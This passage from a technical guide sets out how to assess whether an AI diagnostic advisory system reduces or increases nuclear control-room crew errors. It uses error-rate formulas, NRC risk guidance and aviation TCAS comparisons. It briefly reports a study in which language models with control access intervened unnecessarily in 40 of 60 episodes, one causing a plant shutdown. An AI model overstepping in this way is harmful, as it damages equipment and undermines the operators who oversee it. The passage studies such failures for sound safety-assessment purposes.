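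The unaided error rate, h, lies between 0.03 and 0.1. The upper value is SPAR-H's 0.01 for a diagnosis, multiplied by 5 for high complexity and by 2 for high stress. Two overlapping faults fit Whaley and colleagues' description of a highly complex task as very difficult and ambiguous, with many variables and several diagnoses to make at once.

The stress rating is harder to defend. Unexpected alarms and a threat to plant safety count as high stress, but Whaley and colleagues would rate a situation as nominal if the crew expected it, even if it made them anxious. They reserve the higher ratings for events beyond what operators have experienced or trained for, so a crew who had practised this combination of faults would not qualify for one. Complexity also often causes stress, so applying a multiplier for each may count the same influence twice. Without the stress multiplier, h is 0.05.

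The lower value, 0.03, falls between two other SPAR-H results. A moderately complex diagnosis has a multiplier of 2, which gives 0.02 under nominal stress and 0.04 under high stress.

### The result at every corner

The error rate with the system is E = (1 − q)a + qb, as derived earlier. At h = 0.1, E is 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 1, or 0.088. The crew fail 88 times in 1,000 such events, compared with 100 without the system, so the system appears to help. At h = 0.03, E is 0.96 × 0.015 + 0.04 × 1, or about 0.054. The crew fail about 54 times, compared with 30 without the system, so it may do harm.

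The table combines the ends of each range. The favourable value of q, 0.01, is the observed error rate. The favourable value of b, 0.3, assumes a safeguard that the plant does not yet have.

| h | q | b | E | Change in failures per 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.053 | −48 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.060 | −41 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.060 | −40 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.088 | −12 |
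| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.018 | −12 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.025 | −5 |
| 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.026 | −4 |
| 0.03 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.054 | +24 |

The system does harm in only one of the eight rows, but that row uses all the pessimistic values, so the system fails the test. Because it helps when the values are favourable, the case needs refining.

The favourable result at h = 0.1 is also fragile. With q = 0.04 and b = 1, the system reduces failures only if the unaided error rate is above 7.7 per cent. If a reviewer removes the stress multiplier, h falls to 0.05 and E is 0.064, so the system goes from preventing 12 failures per 1,000 events to adding 14.

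### Which number to work on next

Improving the effect of correct advice cannot change the result at h = 0.03, because E would be 0.04 even if the crew never failed when the advice was right. The assessor can change the result only by showing that b is below 0.39, that q is below about 1.5 per cent, or that h is above 7.7 per cent.

Work on h could take a long time. If crews working alone really fail 10 per cent of the time, it would take roughly 400 unaided simulator runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is above 7.7 per cent. If the true rate is 3 per cent, the runs would only confirm the problem.

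More testing of the same model would not lower q enough, because its observed error rate is 1 per cent and doubling even a perfectly precise estimate gives 2 per cent. The assessor would first have to make the test cases match real events, so that doubling is no longer needed. That alone would still leave the limit too high, at 2 per cent. If the model continued to err 1 per cent of the time, bringing the limit down to 1.5 per cent would take about 1,600 representative cases, though a better model might need far fewer.

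Much less evidence could show that b is below 0.3. If nine crews each received a convincing wrong diagnosis and all identified the leak in time, the 95 per cent upper limit on b would be 0.28. With one failure, the assessor would need 14 crews for a limit below 0.3, and with two failures, 19. A single reactor usually has only five or six crews, so a utility would probably have to include several plants, but that is still more practical than 400 simulator runs.

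Another reason to measure b is that the results of existing experiments fall on both sides of the break-even value of 0.39. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of 42 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, although the trainers had told them to check. Without the aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Adjusted for a crew who err 3 per cent of the time when working alone, this gives a b of 0.40, just above break-even.

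In their second experiment, 9 of 44 students followed the aid when it first failed. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a version of the same simulation and found that 17 of 23 students followed a wrong diagnosis, a much higher rate. An assessor who took a value from one of these experiments could reach either verdict, depending on which experiment they chose.

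### Repeating the calculation with a safeguard

Suppose the plant trains its crews with convincing wrong diagnoses and this lowers b to 0.3. At h = 0.03, E is 0.0144 + 0.012, or about 0.026. The crew fail about 26 times in 1,000 events, compared with 30 without the system, so the system now passes. At h = 0.1, they fail 60 times, compared with 100 without it. The unaided error rate at which the system breaks even falls from 7.7 to 2.3 per cent.

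The best support for such a safeguard comes from the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 followed another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Of the 22 students who received 20 correct diagnoses between the two failures, 2 followed the second wrong diagnosis. The upper limit for that group is 0.26, below the 0.3 in the example.

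That result makes 0.3 worth testing but does not justify entering it in the assessment. The students' session lasted about two hours, whereas a crew might go months between a training exercise and a real wrong diagnosis. The students were also diagnosing faults they had just learned to recognise.

The kind of failure included in training also matters. Bahner and colleagues exposed some students to faults that the aid failed to report. When the aid later missed another fault, 18 per cent of those students overlooked it, compared with 80 per cent of the students who had only heard that the aid could fail. But the two groups were about equally likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Since q covers both wrong and missing advice, the plant would have to include both in its training and show that b is no higher than 0.3 for each.

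Bye recommends testing human-AI teams in simulated conditions before a plant uses them. A trial that could justify b = 0.3 would have these features:

- Licensed crews use the system long enough to become accustomed to correct advice.
- The wrong diagnosis comes without warning and fits most of what the crew can see. Other runs leave the diagnosis out.
- The trial takes place as long after the training as the plant's retraining schedule allows.
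- Each crew counts once for each kind of failure, because a crew who have just caught one error will be looking for the next.
- The observer records whether the crew identify the leak within 15 minutes.

A record of which instruments the crew looked at would not be enough. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. In the second experiment, four of five students who made the same mistake after a full check could not correctly recall what they had seen, which suggests that they had looked at the readings without taking them in.

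The safeguard must also leave the benefit of correct advice largely intact, and training that makes crews reject too much good advice would remove it. With b = 0.3 and h = 0.03, the system helps only if a is below 0.019, so correct advice must still prevent at least 37.5 per cent of the crew's errors. Showing this directly would take about 160 simulator runs with correct advice and no failures. A smaller trial could use harder events, in which unaided crews fail often, and compare the failure rates with and without correct advice. The assessor would then have to argue that the proportional improvement carries over to the original event.

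#### If the model is worse than the tests suggest

Even with the safeguard, the highest tolerable AI error rate is 5.3 per cent at h = 0.03 and 20 per cent at h = 0.1. The model's 99 per cent test score is much better than some published results on comparable tasks. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested three language models, one at two levels of reasoning effort, on upsets in a simulated chemical plant. The models chose each diagnosis from a list of 12, and their final diagnosis was wrong in 63 of 156 episodes, or 40 per cent. They could also query a simulation that had been given the exact state of the plant and the disturbance under way, which no real control room has.

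Another test used a simulated underwater vehicle whose centre of gravity had shifted. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026), the best model included the true cause among its top three diagnoses in 85 to 90 per cent of trials, but ranked it first less often.

These were different tasks, and a stronger model might do much better. But a model that was wrong 40 per cent of the time would fail at every combination of h and b in the table. An assessor who sees 6 errors in 600 cases should therefore ask whether the cases were too easy. The assessor should also grade the first diagnosis the crew would see. In Alhazmi's main configuration, the final diagnosis was right in 26 of 39 episodes, but the first was right in only 10.

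### The record

The assessor records each assumption and the direction in which it biases the comparison. "Against" means that the assumption makes the system look worse than it probably is.

| Assumption | Value | Basis | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided error rate, h | 0.03 | Low end of a range based on SPAR-H | Against the system |
| Error rate under correct advice, a | 0.015 | Half of h, by analogy with students and physicians | Unknown without crew data |
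| AI error rate, q | 0.04 | Upper limit from 600 cases, doubled | Against, unless real events are much harder than the tests |
| Error rate under wrong advice, b | 1 | Bound that needs no data | Against the system |
| The same, with training | 0.3 | Target for a simulator trial | For the system until a trial supports it |
| False alarms | Left out | The event tree begins with a real leak | For the system |
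| Severity | All failures count equally | Simplification | For the system if a wrong diagnosis does more damage than a late one |

The false alarms may be important. In 60 of Alhazmi's episodes, the right decision was to leave the plant alone, but the models intervened in 40 of them, and one of those interventions led to a shutdown. Those models could change the plant's settings themselves, whereas a control room crew could ignore an unnecessary suggestion. The assessor still needs a separate calculation for crews who act on an unnecessary suggestion.

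The rest of the record gives the result, the decision and the conditions of use.

| Entry | What the assessor writes |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | Accept if E is below h on the pessimistic values; dated before the calculation |
| Result without the safeguard | E = 0.054 against h = 0.03; E = 0.088 against h = 0.1 |
| Result with the safeguard | E = 0.026 against h = 0.03; E = 0.060 against h = 0.1 |
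| Decision | Refine; simulator use only |
| Evidence needed for acceptance | A 95 per cent upper limit on b of 0.3 or less, for both wrong and missing advice; evidence that correct advice prevents at least 37.5 per cent of errors; a separate assessment of false alarms |
| Conditions of use after acceptance | This event only, with the screen off in others; the tested model, instructions and data feed; regular practice with wrong and missing diagnoses; no way for operators to suggest a cause to the model |
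| Reasons to reopen the assessment | Any update; a new alarm system or procedure; an upper limit on q above 4 per cent; crews missing more errors in practice than in the trial |

The data feed belongs in the conditions because a small change to it can alter the advice. Alhazmi's main model at first took no action in three runs of a scenario where the product was well off its target composition. The summary it received listed the target and the measurement separately. When Alhazmi added the difference between them, the model made the right correction in all three runs.

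An update would use up most of the margin. If the assessor added one percentage point to q to account for it, as in the earlier example, E with the safeguard in place would rise to 0.029, just below the unaided rate of 0.03.

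## Judging whether the result supports a claim of net benefit

Suppose the simulator trial goes well, and the crew's error rate with the system, E, comes out below the unaided rate, h, on pessimistic values. The utility can then claim that crews do better with the system, provided that five conditions hold:

- Every input is pessimistic for this comparison, and not just for the plant's total risk.
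- The assessor can defend the range from which each input comes.
- The calculation allows for errors that occur together.
- The mix of situations in the calculation matches the mix in use.
- No way of failing is missing.

The unaided error rate causes the most trouble, because the normal habits of nuclear safety assessment push it in the wrong direction.

### The unaided error rate

Rearranging the formula for E shows what h does to the comparison:

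E − h = q(b − h) − (1 − q)(h − a)

The first term is the harm from wrong advice, and the second is the gain from right advice. A higher h reduces the harm and, unless a rises just as much, increases the gain. Overestimating h therefore biases both terms in the system's favour.

Suppose the advice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, crews then fail half the time, and right advice halves their errors. The plant's PSA gives h as 0.1, the NRC's usual minimum for screening an action after an accident begins. E is then 0.059, so the system appears to prevent 41 failures in every 1,000 events. But if crews really fail only 1 per cent of the time, E is 0.0149, and the system adds about 5 failures per 1,000. If right advice leaves a share k of the crew's errors in place, the system helps only when

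h > qb / (1 − (1 − q)k)

which is about 2 per cent in this example. An analyst who put 0.1 into the PSA years ago was being cautious about the plant's total risk, and had no reason to think about a comparison like this one.

#### What the American guidance asks for

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains how a utility can use PSA to justify a change to the terms on which its plant is licensed. The NRC announced the current version, Revision 3, in January 2018. One of the guide's main measures is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage the reactor's fuel.

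| Calculated change in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | The NRC's position |
|---|---|
| A clear decrease | The change meets this part of the guide |
| An increase below 1 in a million | The NRC will consider it without a figure for total risk, unless the total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| An increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will consider it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
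| A larger increase | The NRC would not normally consider it |

Meeting these limits does not entitle a utility to claim a net benefit. Suppose a confusing tube leak occurs once in 500 years at a plant, one crew failure in 100 leads to core damage, and the advisory system adds 24 crew failures per 1,000 such leaks. Core damage frequency then rises by about 0.5 in a million per year, which is small enough for the NRC to consider. The utility could therefore get approval for a system that makes its crews slightly more likely to fail.

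For the middle range of increases, a utility has to estimate both the change in risk and the total risk, so the assessor has to run the calculation twice, with a low h for the change and a high h for the total.

The NRC does not require a figure for total core damage frequency when a change produces a net decrease in it. It expects that a utility can generally argue for the decrease by reasoning about the change, without detailed calculation. That works for adding a second pump, but an advisory system prevents some errors and causes others, so the utility needs a value for h to tell whether there is a net decrease.

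#### How a cautious model can hide a danger

Regulatory Guide 1.174 tells analysts to understand the conservative and nonconservative biases in a PSA before they compare its results with the limits. Drouin and colleagues explain that conservative assumptions in one part of a model can mask the significance of another part. They calculate a change in risk by subtracting the original model's result from the modified model's result, so an error in the original model can affect both the total risk and the change.

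The most direct treatment is *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014), which shows that conservatism in a base model becomes "hidden optimism" when analysts use the model to compare two states of a plant. Its example is a safety function with two independent barriers, one of which is out of service for maintenance.

| | Each barrier fails | Both in service | One removed | Risk multiplies by |
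|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative estimate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Best estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the maintenance takes 12 hours a year, those hours account for 12 per cent of the annual risk under the conservative model and 58 per cent under the best estimate. A manager using the conservative model might reasonably try to reduce risk elsewhere and miss the hours when most of it arises.

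El-Shanawany's result concerns the relative increase. In absolute terms, the conservative model overstates the effect of removing a barrier by a factor of about ten. An advisory system is harder to assess, because an inflated h can reverse even the sign of the absolute change, as in the example with a PSA value of 0.1.

An assessor can check each input with a test from EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008). Under this test, an analyst can generally set a conservative bias aside if removing it would make an already acceptable result more acceptable. A pessimistic q or b passes because replacing it with a realistic value lowers E. An inflated h fails, even if the PSA's documentation describes it as conservative, because a realistic value would make the system look worse.

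#### Finding a low value that is still defensible

If the assessor has simulator runs without the system, the natural choice for h is the lower confidence limit. For k failures in n runs, the spreadsheet formula for the 95 per cent lower limit is BETA.INV(0.05, k, n − k + 1). Ten failures in 100 runs give a best estimate of 10 per cent and a lower limit of about 5.5 per cent. Two failures give a lower limit of about 0.4 per cent. With no failures, the limit is zero and the system cannot pass. This is a problem for a utility with excellent crews, but it is hard to show that a system reduces errors when none have been observed without it.

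Without such runs, the assessor has to use the low end of the range from an HRA method. EPRI recommends running a PSA with all its human error probabilities at their 5th percentiles, and again with all of them at their 95th. The two PSA results show how much the plant's risk depends on human error, but neither covers the worst case for an advisory system, which is a low h combined with a high b.

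The baseline has to be a crew who trained and worked without the system. Crews who have relied on it for two years may be out of practice and so fail more often when tested without it. Comparing their results with and without the system would then overstate its benefit, because some of those failures would be due to skills they lost by relying on it.

The opposite problem arises after the assessment if an analyst leaves b = 1 in the plant's PSA, because the next project to protect crews from bad advice will then seem to achieve far more than it does. The NRC warns that analysts need care when they reuse a model built with conservative screening for a purpose it was not built for. The assessor should keep the screening values out of the permanent model or label them clearly.

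### When the other inputs let the claim down

#### A range that nobody can defend

Suppose a team tests a model on 100 cases, finds one error, and doubles the observed rate to 2 per cent as a pessimistic estimate. The 95 per cent upper limit for one error in 100 cases is about 4.7 per cent, so the doubled rate is too low to cover chance variation in the sample, let alone any difference between the test and a real emergency.

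Drouin and colleagues describe how NRC staff review pessimistic analyses. If a utility says its analysis is bounding, the staff check that it covers the worst credible outcome, in both severity and likelihood. If the analysis is conservative but not bounding, they look for a credible outcome worse than any it considers. "Credible" here means that relevant experts could believe it and that it has a sound technical basis.

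A reviewer could treat b the same way. If b = 1, the only remaining question is how bad the resulting failures would be. If b = 0.3, the reviewer should try to describe a believable crew that would do worse, such as one that last practiced handling wrong advice eleven months ago, and check whether the trial included anyone like them.

#### Errors that fall on the same events

Averaging q and b over easy and hard events makes the error rate look too low, as Strigini and colleagues showed for mammograms, and can reverse the conclusion about net benefit. Suppose a fifth of events are hard. Without the model, crews fail on half of the hard events and none of the easy ones, so h is 10 per cent. The model is wrong on 40 per cent of the hard events and none of the easy ones, so q is 8 per cent. Correct advice halves the crews' errors.

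To measure b, the assessor plants wrong advice at random across all events. Crews fail 20 per cent of the time on the easy events and 90 per cent on the hard ones, an average of 34 per cent. The formula gives

E = 0.92 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.34 = 0.073

and the system passes comfortably. In service, however, all of the model's errors fall on hard events. The real error rate is

E = 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.102

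which is slightly worse than having no system. The assessor could have avoided the mistake by calculating the hard and easy events separately, or by planting wrong advice only where the model tends to produce it.

#### A different mix of work

An average benefit can also disappear when the mix of tasks changes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Suppose a control room system raised failures by 19 points on unfamiliar events and reduced them by 5 points on familiar ones. It would help overall only if unfamiliar events made up less than 5/24, or about 21 per cent, of its use.

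Crews may consult the system mainly when they are stuck. The events on which they use it would then be harder than the plant's average event, and a demand profile taken from the plant's event log would be too easy. The assessor can ask crews in a simulator trial when they looked at the advice, and weight the situations accordingly.

#### Harm that the event tree leaves out

The NRC allows a utility to argue that a change has benefits missing from the numbers, but warns it to check for missing harms too, such as increased operator burden. Reading advice takes operators time even when the advice is right. The NRC also asks whether a change creates new human errors, or new dependencies that could defeat several safeguards at once. One language model advising every shift would be such a dependency, because a fault in it would affect every crew.

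Siddique describes a slower harm in work where engineers use AI to draft safety analyses. Managers see the AI produce a draft in minutes and cut the time they allow for the whole job, so the engineers' own contribution gets worse. The argument is theoretical, but a utility could make the same mistake by reducing staff or training because the advisory system seems to make up for the loss. The assessment would then assume a larger or better-trained crew than the utility has.

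The list of failure paths is itself a safety analysis, and assessors may be tempted to ask a language model for a first draft. Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI's list spend most of their effort checking it and have trouble thinking of hazards that don't fit its categories. In the arrangements Siddique considers safest, people do the core analysis themselves or analyse the system separately from the AI before anyone combines the results. An assessor who wants to claim that no path is missing should at least write their own list before looking at the model's.

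### Fewer errors can mean more harm

So far, every failure has counted equally. Suppose crews use a system 1,000 times a year, 990 times in minor disturbances and 10 times in severe ones. In minor disturbances, it reduces the failure rate from 5 to 3 per cent. In severe ones, crews fail 2 per cent of the time without the system. With it, they always follow its advice, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so they fail 10 per cent of the time even if correct advice prevents every other failure.

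| | Failures without the system | Failures with it | Harm per failure | Harm without | Harm with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor disturbances | 49.5 | 29.7 | 1 | 49.5 | 29.7 |
| Severe disturbances | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total | 49.7 | 30.7 | | 249.5 | 1,029.7 |

The system prevents 38 per cent of failures but quadruples the harm. The harm from the extra severe failures outweighs the benefit once one severe failure counts for more than about 25 minor ones, which is a surprisingly low break-even point.

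To allow for this, let w be the share of demands in each situation. Let L<sub>0</sub> be the average harm when an unaided crew fail, L<sub>a</sub> the harm when they fail despite right advice, and L<sub>b</sub> the harm when they fail after wrong advice. The system has a net benefit if

Σ w[(1 − q)aL<sub>a</sub> + qbL<sub>b</sub>] < Σ whL<sub>0</sub>

where each sum runs over all the situations, with separate values for each. If every failure does the same harm, this reduces to a weighted average of E below a weighted average of h.

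The separate values for L matter even when there is only one situation, because a wrong diagnosis may do more damage than a late one. In the worked control room example with h at 0.1, 40 of the 88 failures with the system begin with wrong advice. The benefit disappears if those failures do, on average, 1.3 times as much harm as the others.

In a nuclear plant, the PSA can supply the weights, because it estimates how likely each crew failure is to end in core damage. Elsewhere, people may disagree about how many minor injuries equal a death. The assessor can avoid that argument if the system doesn't increase harm in any situation, because it then passes under any weights. If it helps in some situations and hurts in others, the simplest remedy is often to switch it off in those where it hurts.

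### How aviation compares risk with and without advice

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves. If the instruction is wrong, or the other aircraft does something unexpected, the manoeuvre can cause a collision between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

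Analysts therefore measure TCAS by a risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with TCAS / risk of collision without TCAS

Analysts of collision avoidance systems build a model of aircraft encounters from radar recordings and simulate each encounter twice, once with the system and once without. In many studies they count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then divide the risk with the system by the risk without it, so a ratio of 0.1 means that the system removes nine-tenths of the risk. For a control room, the equivalent ratio is E/h.

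The analysts then divide the ratio into two parts. Unresolved risk comes from encounters that would have ended in a collision without TCAS and still do with it. Induced risk comes from encounters that would have been safe without TCAS but end in a collision with it. Regulators and airlines may tolerate a little induced risk in return for a large overall reduction, but they can see how much they are accepting.

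The same division works for any study that records people's answers before and after advice. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians alone were wrong in 215 of 736 decisions. After seeing the model's advice, they were still wrong in 105 of those and newly wrong in 23 others. The unresolved part is 105/215, or 0.49, and the induced part is 23/215, or 0.11, which add up to a risk ratio of 0.60. The usual summary, that errors fell by 40 per cent, omits the 23 decisions in which physicians abandoned a right answer.

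#### Varying the pilots' response

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets limits on the ratio in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flight. They apply to the system's logic under a standard set of encounters and depend on the other aircraft.

| The other aircraft | Highest permitted risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Has no collision avoidance system | 0.18 |
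| Has one, but its pilots do not respond | 0.32 |
| Has one, and its pilots respond | 0.04 |

The limit is eight times as high when the other pilots ignore their instructions as when they follow them. It is also higher than when the other aircraft has no system. Two equipped aircraft coordinate their instructions, so one may be relying on a manoeuvre that the other never makes. If a quarter of the other crews did not respond, the limits of 0.04 and 0.32 would imply a ratio of 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.32, or 0.11, nearly three times the figure for full compliance.

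These limits also assume that a pilot who responds does so promptly. The standard pilot starts to manoeuvre five seconds after the first instruction and accelerates at a quarter of gravity. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, compared that assumption with radar recordings of pilots near Boston who had received an instruction to climb. Only 13 per cent responded as assumed, and 24 per cent moved in the opposite direction. Some may have had the other aircraft in sight and judged the instruction unnecessary. Even so, a risk ratio calculated for the standard pilot is a poor estimate of the ratio those pilots achieved.

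The worst combination of responses occurred over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, when two aircraft collided and 71 people died. The crew of a Russian airliner received a TCAS instruction to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The crew of a cargo aircraft followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. Both TCAS units were working, and the collision depended on the conflicting instruction from the controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions. An assessor of a control room system should similarly ask what happens when the shift supervisor or a procedure contradicts the advice on the screen.

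#### What carries over to the control room

The most useful lesson from TCAS is that a trial should include events in which nothing is wrong. If analysts had tested TCAS only on aircraft that were about to collide, they could not have found any risk that TCAS itself induced. Likewise, a control room trial that consists entirely of tube leaks cannot show a crew damaging a healthy plant on the system's advice.

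Overstating the baseline also distorts the result here, as it does in a PSA. If an encounter model contains too many near collisions, the induced risk becomes a smaller fraction of the total, and TCAS looks safer than it is. Aviation analysts can check their model against radar records of ordinary traffic, but nuclear assessors have few real emergencies to compare with theirs.

The simulation method carries over less well. An analyst can replay the same encounter with and without TCAS because the aircraft obey known physics and the pilot model is simple. But a crew cannot diagnose the same tube leak twice without the first attempt affecting the second, so the assessor has to compare different crews or similar events. The assessor then needs more runs to separate the effect of the advice from the differences between those crews or events.

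### Three verdicts

The choice to accept, refine or reject a system corresponds to three verdicts on the claim of net benefit.

| Verdict | Result | What the utility can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The system comes out ahead even on the values least favourable to it | Crews do better with this version in this use |
| Not shown | The answer depends on which defensible values the assessor enters | Neither benefit nor harm |
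| Shown to be harmful | The system comes out behind even on the values most favourable to it | Crews do worse with this version in this use |

Showing harm requires as much care as showing benefit, but the cautious choice is now a high value for h and low values for a, q and b. If q × b still exceeds h, the system does harm even if crews never fail when its advice is right. For example, suppose crews alone fail at most once in 1,000 events, the advice is wrong at least 0.5 per cent of the time, and crews fail at least 40 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Cases of wrong advice alone then produce at least 2 failures per 1,000 events, at least twice the unaided rate.

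Failing a pessimistic screen is much weaker evidence than passing one, because many useful systems would fail it. Suppose crews fail 5 per cent of the time alone and 2 per cent with right advice, and the advice is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If they fail 30 per cent of the time when it is wrong, the system reduces failures from 50 to 34 per 1,000 events. If the assessor instead sets b to 1, so that crews always fail when the advice is wrong, the estimate rises to 69 and the system fails the screen. The extra 35 failures come entirely from that assumption. Drouin and colleagues likewise recommend a realistic analysis when conservative screening suggests that an uncertainty might change the decision.

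People will be tempted to read "net benefit not shown" as "probably fine" if they want the system and as "unsafe" if they don't. The assessor can discourage both readings by stating which value determines the result and what measurement would show whether there is a net benefit.

#### How long a pass lasts

A pass applies only to the version and use that the assessor examined. TCAS is an example, although its logic changes far less often than a language model does. After Überlingen and other incidents, engineers found that version 7.0 could be too slow to reverse its instructions when one aircraft did not follow them. Version 7.1 corrected this, but analysts had to repeat the safety comparison because the old ratios applied to the earlier logic.

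The NRC expects a utility to monitor a change after approval to confirm that the conclusions behind it remain valid. The monitoring has to detect a decline in performance before it affects safety. When the real event is too rare to observe, the NRC accepts the nearest available evidence, including tests under similar conditions and performance in training. For an advisory system, that evidence could be the share of the system's wrong diagnoses that crews catch in their regular simulator training.

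The guide calls for a slower, staged introduction when the uncertainty is greater. A utility might start with one kind of event at one plant. This limits the damage if the assessment is wrong, and it means crews elsewhere, who have not used the system, can still provide a valid baseline.

### The cost of withholding a system that works

Screening systems on pessimistic estimates can keep a good system out of use, and people may die as a result. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a system prevents 10 failures per 1,000 events and a 20 per cent chance that it adds 20. Using it would prevent an average of 4 failures per 1,000 events, but a rule that accepts only systems that pass on worst-case estimates would reject it.

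The objection has support within the nuclear industry. The NRC wants a PSA to be realistic and the decision-maker to add any caution afterwards. It quotes a 1991 warning from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that when conservative assumptions feed a conservative decision, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered". Delaying a safety system can also lead to deaths. In 1986, an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Engineers had spent years developing TCAS, but Congress did not order large airliners to carry it until the next year.

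The average reduction of 4 failures per 1,000 depends on an 80 per cent chance that the system helps, and nobody has the data to support such a figure for control room advice. If the chance is 60 per cent instead, the system adds 2 failures per 1,000 on average. An assessor who relied on the average would be replacing a pessimistic guess about over-trust with an optimistic guess about the system's overall effect.

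The stronger reply is that "not shown" leads to a trial rather than a ban, so caution loses only the benefit the system would have provided during the trial. That loss depends on how often the event occurs. Suppose 100 reactors each have the confusing tube leak once in 500 years. Delaying the system for two years affects 0.4 events on average. At 4 failures per 1,000 events, the delay adds 0.0016 expected failures, which is small enough to accept in order to find out whether the system works.

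The same delay could be indefensible in medicine. If doctors would use a system in 100,000 cases a year, waiting two years at 4 failures per 1,000 cases would lead to 800 failures. Frequent use also lets a hospital run a controlled trial in weeks, so it need not rely on pessimistic guesses for long. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for rare emergencies, where evidence from actual use would take decades to collect and one failure could do enormous harm.

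A utility may still choose to use a system that hasn't been shown to provide a net benefit, for instance because its crews are overloaded and no better help is available. That can be a reasonable bet, but the utility should describe it as one, record the probabilities behind it, and not tell its crews or the public that the safety assessment found that the system makes them better off.

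## When bounds are too pessimistic to help, and how to replace them with measurements

An advisory system can fail a pessimistic screen because it misleads crews, or because the assessor multiplied several cautious values together. Suppose the assessor wants to know how often wrong advice about a confusing tube leak would lead to core damage, not counting the accidents that correct advice prevents. That frequency is the product of four numbers, which are invented for this example.

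| Input | Best estimate | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing tube leaks | 1 in 500 years | 1 in 100 years |
| AI error rate, q | 1% | 5% |
| Error rate under wrong advice, b | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chance that a crew failure leads to core damage | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Core damage accidents per million years | 0.08 | 25 |

Each pessimistic value is believable by itself, but together they raise the result by a factor of more than 300. The NRC would consider an increase as small as 0.08 in a million per year without a figure for total risk, but it would not normally consider an increase of 25 in a million per year.

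The pessimistic result is extreme if b stays at 1 and the other three inputs are independent and lognormally distributed, each with a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its pessimistic value. PSA analysts often use the lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, for uncertain rates. Together, the three pessimistic values multiply the best estimate by 125. Under these assumptions, the product has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding about 16 times the best estimate and about a 1 in 450 chance of exceeding 125 times. Using 16 instead of 125 lowers the result from 25 accidents per million years to about 3.

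Jamali's *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses* (2015) makes the same argument with lognormal inputs, and adds that the gap often grows faster than expert analysts expect. British nuclear operators have turned this argument into practical advice. The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) gives the example of a radiation dose calculated from three inputs. If each input is set ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times too high. The guide recommends values near the 95th percentile for about two inputs and mean values for the rest. For the three uncertain inputs in the tube leak example, that gives about 40 times the best estimate, which is still cautious but much closer to 16 than 125 is. This advice is for design basis analysis, which requires conservatism. The guide says PSA should normally use best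 estimates.

A comparison of crews with and without the system is less exposed to this problem. The frequency of leaks and the chance of core damage multiply the failures on both sides, so they cannot change which side does better unless some failures do more damage than others. Over-trust cannot exceed 1, so most of the stacking probably happens inside q, where the allowances described earlier raised an observed error rate of 1 per cent to 13 per cent. An assessor who gives extra weight to difficult cases, and then doubles the result because real events are harder than tests, has probably counted the same doubt twice.

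### Effort in the wrong place

Too much caution can also lead operators to solve a problem they do not have. At one British site, an analysis overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, so the operator installed an interlock to keep people out while fuel was there. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock was working, but the radiation was too weak to trigger it. The Safety Directors Forum describes another plant that installed four cooling coils in a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid and found that they cooled it too much. Operators shut two coils down. This created a new hazard, because liquid could leak into an idle coil and flow out past the shielding when someone restarted it.

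In a PSA, cautious assumptions can change the ranking of the risks. Saunders and Burns (2014), in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, recalculated the fire risk at three American plants after relaxing assumptions in ten areas. The calculated core damage frequency fell by up to about a factor of ten. At one plant, a fire in temporarily stored materials rose from about 5 per cent of the fire risk to about 40 per cent, because the inflated estimates for other fires came down. If the total there fell tenfold, the risk from that fire hardly changed, since 5 per cent of 10 is 0.5 and 40 per cent of 1 is 0.4.

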